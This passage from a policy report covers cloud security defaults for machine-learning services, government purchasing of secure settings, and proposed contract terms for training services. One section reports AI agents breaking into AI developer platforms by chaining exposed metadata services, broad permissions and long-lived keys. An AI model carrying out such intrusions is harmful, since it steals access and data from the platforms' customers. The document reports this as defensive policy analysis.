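Suppose 20 per cent of a company's cloud machines have a secure setting, the company replaces 30 per cent of its machines each year, and 90 per cent of the new ones keep a new secure default. After one year, the remaining machines contribute 14 percentage points (70 per cent of 20) and the new machines contribute 27 (90 per cent of 30), so the total is 41 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 56 per cent after two years and 66 per cent after three. The share keeps rising towards a limit of 90 per cent.

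The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the company also makes half of its remaining insecure old machines secure, once, during the first year. In the other, only 42 per cent of new machines are secure, the figure Datadog measured for IMDSv2 in 2024.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New default, 90% keep it | 20% | 41% | 56% | 66% |
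| Same, plus half of old insecure machines fixed in year 1 | 20% | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| Only 42% of new machines secure | 20% | 27% | 31% | 34% |

Fixing old machines adds 28 points in the first year. This advantage shrinks to 14 points by the third year, because the company would have replaced many of those machines anyway. Fixing half of them is a realistic goal for IMDSv2, because 56 per cent of the machines that did not require it in 2024 had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks.

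The calculation assumes that every machine is equally likely to be replaced, but in practice some last for years and others for hours. If the company never replaces half of its machines and replaces 60 per cent of the others each year, the average replacement rate is still 30 per cent, but the secure share reaches only 49 per cent after two years and 53 per cent after three. It cannot exceed 55 per cent unless somebody changes the old machines. Old credentials persist in the same way. According to Datadog, the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2026.

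Growth can make progress look better than it is. Suppose the company in the first example starts with 1,000 machines, 800 of them insecure. If the total stays the same, 590 machines are still insecure after a year, and the secure share is 41 per cent. If the company also adds 200 machines under the new default, the secure share is 49 per cent, but 610 machines are insecure. A cloud provider that gains many customers after changing a default would also see its secure share rise, without having protected any more of its existing customers.

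Training jobs should pick up a new default quickly, but buckets that hold old checkpoints may keep their old settings for years, and notebooks fall somewhere in between. A setting can also change after someone creates a resource. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) therefore recommends combining secure defaults with "drift detection", software that detects when a setting no longer matches its approved value.

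### Notebooks, service accounts and keys in machine-learning services

Surveys of machine-learning services mostly count how many customers have a risky setting at one point in time. They show that permissive defaults are common, but not what happens when a provider changes one.

The security company Orca reported in 2024 that 98 per cent of the organisations it studied had not disabled the default root access on SageMaker notebooks. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found root access on at least one notebook in about 91 per cent of organisations that had set up SageMaker. Each company scanned its own customers, so the difference is not evidence of improvement.

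Counting organisations with at least one root-enabled notebook can also make the problem look more widespread than it is. If an organisation has 20 notebooks and each independently has an 11 per cent chance of having root access, the chance that at least one has it is 90 per cent. Tenable's result could therefore reflect root access on nearly every notebook or on only one in nine. The true share is probably high because root access is on by default, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

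Google Cloud's broadly privileged default account raises the same issue. Among organisations that used machine-learning notebooks, Tenable found that 77 per cent had at least one with this account. Datadog instead counted virtual machines of all kinds and found that 33 per cent had sensitive permissions through the account in September 2024, down from 37 per cent a year earlier. The share with the most serious permission, the right to edit almost everything in a project, fell from 20 to 13 per cent, while the share with full read access to storage rose from 17 to 20 per cent. Google's stricter default for organisations created since May 2024 was too recent to explain much of the fall, so either existing customers changed their settings or the sample changed.

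Tenable found that about 14 per cent of organisations using Bedrock, AWS's service for running and customising models, had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of training data, though a bucket without the block is not necessarily open. It also found that 5 per cent had at least one bucket with overly broad permissions.

#### Clouds with different defaults

Comparing several clouds in the same month rules out the effect of changes over time, although their customers may differ. In September 2026 Datadog examined long-lived keys for AI services, which are dangerous because a thief can keep using them until somebody cancels them. Azure creates such keys by default, and 97 per cent of organisations using its AI service left them in place. Bedrock does not rely on them, and 17 per cent of organisations on it used them, as did nearly half of those using Google's Gemini.

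The Azure percentage counts organisations where the keys exist and work, even if nobody uses them, while the other two count only organisations that use them. But an unused key can still leak, and the 97 per cent figure is strong evidence that customers rarely remove a risky option that the provider has set up for them. All three services mainly run finished models, so the result applies to training only by analogy.

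Network defaults show a similar difference. In 2023 Datadog found that 13 per cent of virtual machines on Google Cloud accepted connections from the internet, compared with 7 per cent on AWS and 3 per cent on Azure. Datadog suspected that the cause was Google's default network, whose firewall rules let anyone on the internet try to log in remotely.

Customers do change some defaults. Kubernetes clusters on AWS do not keep audit logs by default, but in 2024 a little under three-quarters of those in Datadog's sample kept them. Datadog sells software for storing and searching logs, so its customers are unusually likely to have turned them on. Almost half of the clusters in the sample exposed their control interface to the internet.

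### Break-ins at AI platforms in October 2026

A more secure setting should make some attacks fail, but the surveys of settings do not record which customers were later attacked. The evidence that these settings matter comes from individual cases. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* cites public reports of flaws that exposed the metadata service, including two critical ones affecting the US Department of Defense. Such reports show that attackers could use the weakness, but not how many attacks IMDSv2 has prevented.

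The most recent break-ins are closer to training infrastructure. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud-security company Wiz list nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more in the first days of November. The list includes Lightning AI, where customers train models. They describe a series of attacks by AI agents that led to large-scale theft of access to language models. They do not connect the incidents to particular defaults, and a list of victims cannot show whether platforms with stricter settings fared better.

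Datadog reports that AI agents have broken into major platforms by combining ordinary weaknesses such as exposed metadata services, broad permissions and long-lived keys. A secure default for any one of these could interrupt such an attack. But attackers also have many more software flaws to exploit, as the typical cloud service in Datadog's data had four serious known flaws in February 2026 and 16 in November. A provider that improved a default in spring could therefore have seen more break-ins by autumn even if the new default was working.

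A provider could separate the two by giving the new default to a random half of new accounts for several months and comparing break-ins between the halves. Cloud companies already have the records of settings and could run this test without a government's help. Stolen checkpoints would be harder to count than hijacked machines, so the provider would have to start logging who reads each file in both groups before the test began.

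## Using government purchasing to change default settings

When someone steals a customer's checkpoints, the cloud provider bears little of the loss, so it has limited reason to ship stricter defaults. A large government customer might give it one. The argument has three steps:

1. A large buyer insists on a product with secure settings already on.
2. The supplier finds one version cheaper to build and support than two.
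3. Other customers get the safer version, including those who would never have asked for it.

If all three steps work, a government can protect organisations it has no contract with. The first step has worked at least once, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

### When a supplier will keep two versions

Suppose applying a stricter default to every customer would cost a provider $3 million a year in support calls and lost sales, while a separate government edition would cost $5 million a year. The provider would change the default for everyone. But if it could apply the strict setting only to agencies' accounts for $100,000, it would do that, and its other customers would keep the old default.

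These figures are invented, but a cloud provider can vary settings between customers at little cost. It only has to change a value in a template, while a carmaker needs different parts to build a safer model for one country. The argument for using government purchasing is stronger for features that take a lot of engineering. Once a provider has built a new login system for an agency, it can offer the system to everyone at little extra cost, though other customers may still have to turn it on.

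Separate government editions are already common. Microsoft and OpenAI offer them, as described earlier, and Procore's *Secure Configuration Guide* covers a government edition of the company's construction software. FedRAMP's assessment costs have encouraged such editions.

FedRAMP's newer 20x method may weaken that incentive. The consultancy Aprio argues in *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) that automated evidence lets a provider run one commercial cloud and keep adding features, instead of freezing a government version. The provider could still give agencies' accounts different settings within the shared cloud.

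### The Air Force's contract with Microsoft

The best-known attempt to buy secure defaults began in 2002. John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, found that the Air Force was spending more on fixing flaws in Microsoft software and cleaning up after attacks than on the software itself, according to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010). With help from the National Security Agency (NSA), he also found that poor configuration and patching had enabled 85 per cent of successful attacks on government Windows systems.

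Gilligan wanted Microsoft to deliver Windows with secure settings already in place. Microsoft's Washington staff replied that the government should not tell industry how to secure its products, and they resisted for nearly three years. Microsoft agreed only after Gilligan met its chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

The Air Force announced the deal in November 2004. It merged 38 software contracts and nine support contracts into two agreements, according to SC Media's *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*. Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004) put the value at $509 million and quoted Gilligan saying the main reason was "probably security". Merging the contracts probably strengthened his position, since Microsoft now had one large sale at stake instead of dozens of small ones.

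NSA and Air Force experts chose settings that could withstand the NSA's own practice attacks and still let the Air Force's applications run. Microsoft then allowed manufacturers such as Dell and HP to install this configuration before delivery, and tested each security patch on it before release.

The Air Force first tried the configuration at four bases. Most applications worked, and staff adapted the others or moved them to isolated parts of the network. The Air Force then applied a "comply or do not connect" policy to all 525,000 of its personnel, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*. By 2008, more than 500,000 Air Force computers had the configuration, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's standards bearer* (2008).

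#### The reported results

The reported benefits were large, but the figures vary. Some come from Nextgov's *Security First* (2009), by Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Others come from the 2010 Nextgov article, by a colleague of Paller's, and from an Air Force general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Result | Reported figures |
|---|---|
| Time to install an urgent patch | Down from 57 days to 72 hours, or to a day and a half |
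| Savings | Over $100 million in six years (2004 forecast); $100 million every year (2010) |
| Help-desk calls | Down 40 per cent (2009); down by half (2010) |
| Attacks | 85 per cent blocked (2009) |

The patching result is the most credible because it has a clear cause. Technicians had been updating computers by hand, and a standard configuration let them test a patch once and send it out over the network. New software for distributing patches must also have contributed.

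The 85 per cent figure is doubtful. It matches Gilligan's earlier estimate of how many successful attacks had exploited poor configuration and patching, so Paller may have presented an estimate of the problem as the result of fixing it. None of these accounts compares break-ins at the Air Force with those at a similar organisation.

TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) objected that a worm able to infect one standard computer could infect them all. Faster patching reduces this risk for known flaws, but not for flaws that only the attacker knows about. A cloud default carries the same risk because a mistake in it affects every customer who keeps it.

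### The Federal Desktop Core Configuration

In March 2007 OMB extended the idea to all federal agencies. NIST based the new standard, the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, on the Air Force's settings. The first full version had 674 settings for Windows XP and Vista, including password length and who could install software.

The results were much weaker than the Air Force's. In *Information Security* (2010), GAO examined 24 major agencies and found that none had applied every setting to every relevant computer by September 2009, 19 months after the deadline. Eleven had finished applying their own reduced sets. Some agencies departed from up to a fifth of the settings, and 21 of the 23 that supplied lists had relaxed the rule on approved encryption methods.

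Agencies had practical reasons for these exceptions. Some settings broke custom programs or network printing, and others blocked legitimate government websites. OMB had also asked for implementation plans about three months before agencies could see the settings. Most agencies could not estimate the staff time required, but several estimated that implementation and checking software cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

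Agencies' own reports of compliance were unreliable in both directions. The Interior Department's inspector general measured the department's average compliance at 68 per cent, which differed from what the department had told GAO, and found 323 exceptions that nobody had properly approved. When the General Services Administration scanned computers at three other agencies, it found that the agencies had applied more of the policy than they had reported.

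The programme was also a poor test of purchasing power because most agencies did not use theirs. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2008), agencies had to require common security configurations, where appropriate, when buying information technology. GAO found that only eight of the 24 agencies had put the requirement in their contracts, while three had done so in part. The others were mostly changing settings on their own computers after delivery, which gave Microsoft no reason to change what it sold.

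Two agencies told GAO that the configuration had protected them from malicious software, and ten said it had improved their security or their awareness of it. But neither OMB nor the agencies had measured whether it reduced risk or cost.

The 2008 purchasing rule on configuration originated in an OMB memo, and it may not last. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a June proposal from the council that writes the regulation, would rewrite the part that contains the rule and keep requirements not set by statute only if they are essential to sound purchasing.

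### Whether Microsoft's other customers benefited

There is little sign that the Air Force's contract changed the version of Windows Microsoft sold to everyone else. Microsoft did tighten its commercial defaults in this period, for example by turning on the Windows XP firewall for all customers in August 2004. But that change followed a series of damaging worms and came three months before the Air Force announced its deal. In 2010 GAO still described the federal settings as stricter than the manufacturer's defaults.

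The Air Force had bought a special configuration but left Microsoft free to sell a looser one. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to do so, because few home users would have accepted a computer that would not let them install software.

Other organisations could still benefit if they applied the federal settings themselves. NIST published the settings on its website, and Microsoft helped it produce files for applying and testing them. Similarly, in 2003 the Energy Department required Oracle to deliver its database in a secure configuration, which other organisations could also choose, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*. In both cases, other customers gained a tested option, but the default stayed the same.

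In 2023, hackers based in China read US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for detailed logs. After discussions with CISA, Microsoft agreed to give customers inside and outside government more of these logs at no extra charge. Public embarrassment after a serious breach probably mattered more than any contract term, so a buyer could not count on getting the same result again.

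### Pledges, orders and guides since 2023

CISA has since tried to change products for all customers through its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Companies that sign promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals, including wider use of multifactor login and fewer default passwords. The pledge began in May 2024 with 68 companies, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) counted 367 in June 2026.

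Those numbers count the companies that signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, and evidence of progress comes mainly from the companies themselves. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* reported that several described significant improvements after six months. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to companies' own accounts without endorsing them. Officials decided not to remove companies that fell behind, according to an interview in The Record. The pledge is not legally binding, and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that CISA could do little if a company pursued only the goals it liked.

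A buyer could make the pledge more demanding by asking for proof. In August 2024 CISA and the FBI published the *Secure by Demand Guide*, which suggests questions for software suppliers, such as whether they have eliminated default passwords. The guide is only advice, so agencies do not have to ask its questions or reject suppliers that answer badly.

#### Binding settings for Microsoft 365

In December 2024, CISA issued a binding order requiring agencies to adopt secure settings for cloud software. The order, BOD 25-01, draws on the Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project. SecurityWeek reported that agencies had to list their cloud accounts by February 2025, install CISA's checking tools by April and apply the settings by 20 June.

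CISA avoided several of OMB's earlier mistakes. It had finalised the Microsoft 365 settings a year before the order and tried them at a wide range of agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA directs agencies to find, fix cloud security misconfigurations* (2024). CISA's *BOD 25-01* lists 51 settings, compared with 674 in the desktop standard, and software can check them automatically. CISA does not appear to have published how many agencies met the deadline.

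The settings remain mandatory, but as of CISA's July 2025 changes the list covered only Microsoft 365 and no service for training models. The order also makes agencies responsible for applying the settings, so Microsoft can comply with every contract and still ship looser defaults. Microsoft could reasonably make some of the settings the default for all customers, such as limiting shared files to named people. Others suit only agencies, including one that sends reports on forged email to CISA.

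#### FedRAMP's recommendation on defaults

FedRAMP deals with suppliers directly, but its rule only recommends secure defaults. An executive order directed it to "incentivize or require" cloud providers to produce recommended configurations for agencies, according to FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration*. Under the resulting rule, *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026), providers "must" write a guide to their top-level administrator accounts and related security settings, and make it available to agencies. They "should" also make the guide public and set new administrator and other privileged accounts to secure defaults.

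The rule took effect in March 2026, and the grace period ended on 1 July. A provider can comply by clearly explaining a risky default. Agencies must then read the guide and, as under BOD 25-01, configure the service themselves. The recommendation on defaults concerns privileged accounts, so it probably does not cover a training job's internet access.

FedRAMP could strengthen the rule by changing "should" to "must" and extending it to the settings of notebooks and training jobs. MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP intends to keep its 2026 rules stable until the end of 2028, so this may take time.

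The guides could still influence some training systems. Under one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a provider continually compares how it uses another company's systems with that company's security advice. An AI company that fine-tunes models for agencies on rented machines within its certified service should therefore notice when its settings differ from the cloud company's advice.

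### Five requirements for a training service

An agency that rents a managed training service could put the following terms in its contract. Each sets a default that the agency's administrators can change for a particular project.

| Contract term | Who would check | Main cost | Benefit to commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks start without administrator rights, which users can request for a limited time | The agency, by opening a new notebook | Users wait for approval to install some software | Small, since the provider can set this for agencies alone |
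| Training jobs start without internet access and get software packages from a copy the provider maintains | The agency, with a test job that tries to contact an outside server | Maintaining the package copy and repairing broken jobs | Moderate, if the provider offers the package copy to everyone |
| Each job can read only the files listed for it | The agency, with a test job that tries to open another job's checkpoint | Software that creates a narrow service account for every job | Large for beginners, if the provider makes it standard |
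| The service records who reads each checkpoint and keeps the record for a year where the job's users cannot alter it | The agency, by opening a marked file and finding the entry | Storing and searching the records | Small, if other customers have to pay for it |
| A cluster accepts jobs only from users who prove their identity | An outside tester, by submitting a job without credentials | Updating older software and distributing credentials | Large, if the change is in widely used software such as Ray |

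#### What the terms would cost

How much working time researchers lose under the first term depends mostly on how quickly someone approves their requests. If 200 researchers each need administrator rights three times a year and wait two hours each time, together they lose 150 working days a year. Automatic approval for routine packages would remove most of that delay. An agency should therefore include a maximum waiting time in the contract, or its researchers will probably ask for permanent rights.

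Logging only checkpoint reads is cheap. At an assumed price of 10 cents per 100,000 entries, recording a million checkpoint reads would cost $1. Recording 10 billion reads of training data would cost $10,000 and make suspicious entries harder to find.

Blocking internet access would probably cost the most, because the provider has to keep thousands of software packages current and decide what to do when one turns out to be malicious. The agency also depends on the provider to add new packages promptly. A small agency could start by blocking access for projects that use sensitive data and leave other projects connected.

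#### Who can check them

The agency can run most of these tests from its own account, without asking the provider for documents. This matters because the FedRAMP (2026) rules bar agencies from requiring extra information from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. The tests should run automatically every week, since a provider may change a default or a researcher may copy an old template.

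A provider might still object to the terms, since FedRAMP's restriction appears under the heading "No Additional Security Requirements" and another rule directs agencies to let certified services follow FedRAMP's rules. But the restriction mentions only information and materials, so an agency could argue that it may specify the settings of a product it buys. FedRAMP could settle the question by stating that agencies may require secure defaults.

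#### Reaching customers outside government

As written, the five terms protect only the agency's own training jobs. To protect other customers, the contract would also have to require the same settings in the provider's standard commercial service, which the Air Force's deal with Microsoft did not do. In the invented example above, changing the standard service would cost the provider $3 million a year, so the provider would refuse unless the contract earned it more than that.

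Few agencies spend enough on training services to demand secure default settings on their own. They could pool their purchases, as the Air Force did when it merged 47 contracts, or favour suppliers whose commercial defaults are already secure. Either approach could help smaller organisations that train on rented services, but would do little for frontier developers, which write their own configurations.

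Agencies would have the best chance of getting vendors to require that users prove their identity before submitting jobs. Ray's maintainers are already moving toward this, and few legitimate customers want strangers to run code on their clusters. Getting vendors to close internet access for everyone would be much harder, because so many commercial customers rely on it.
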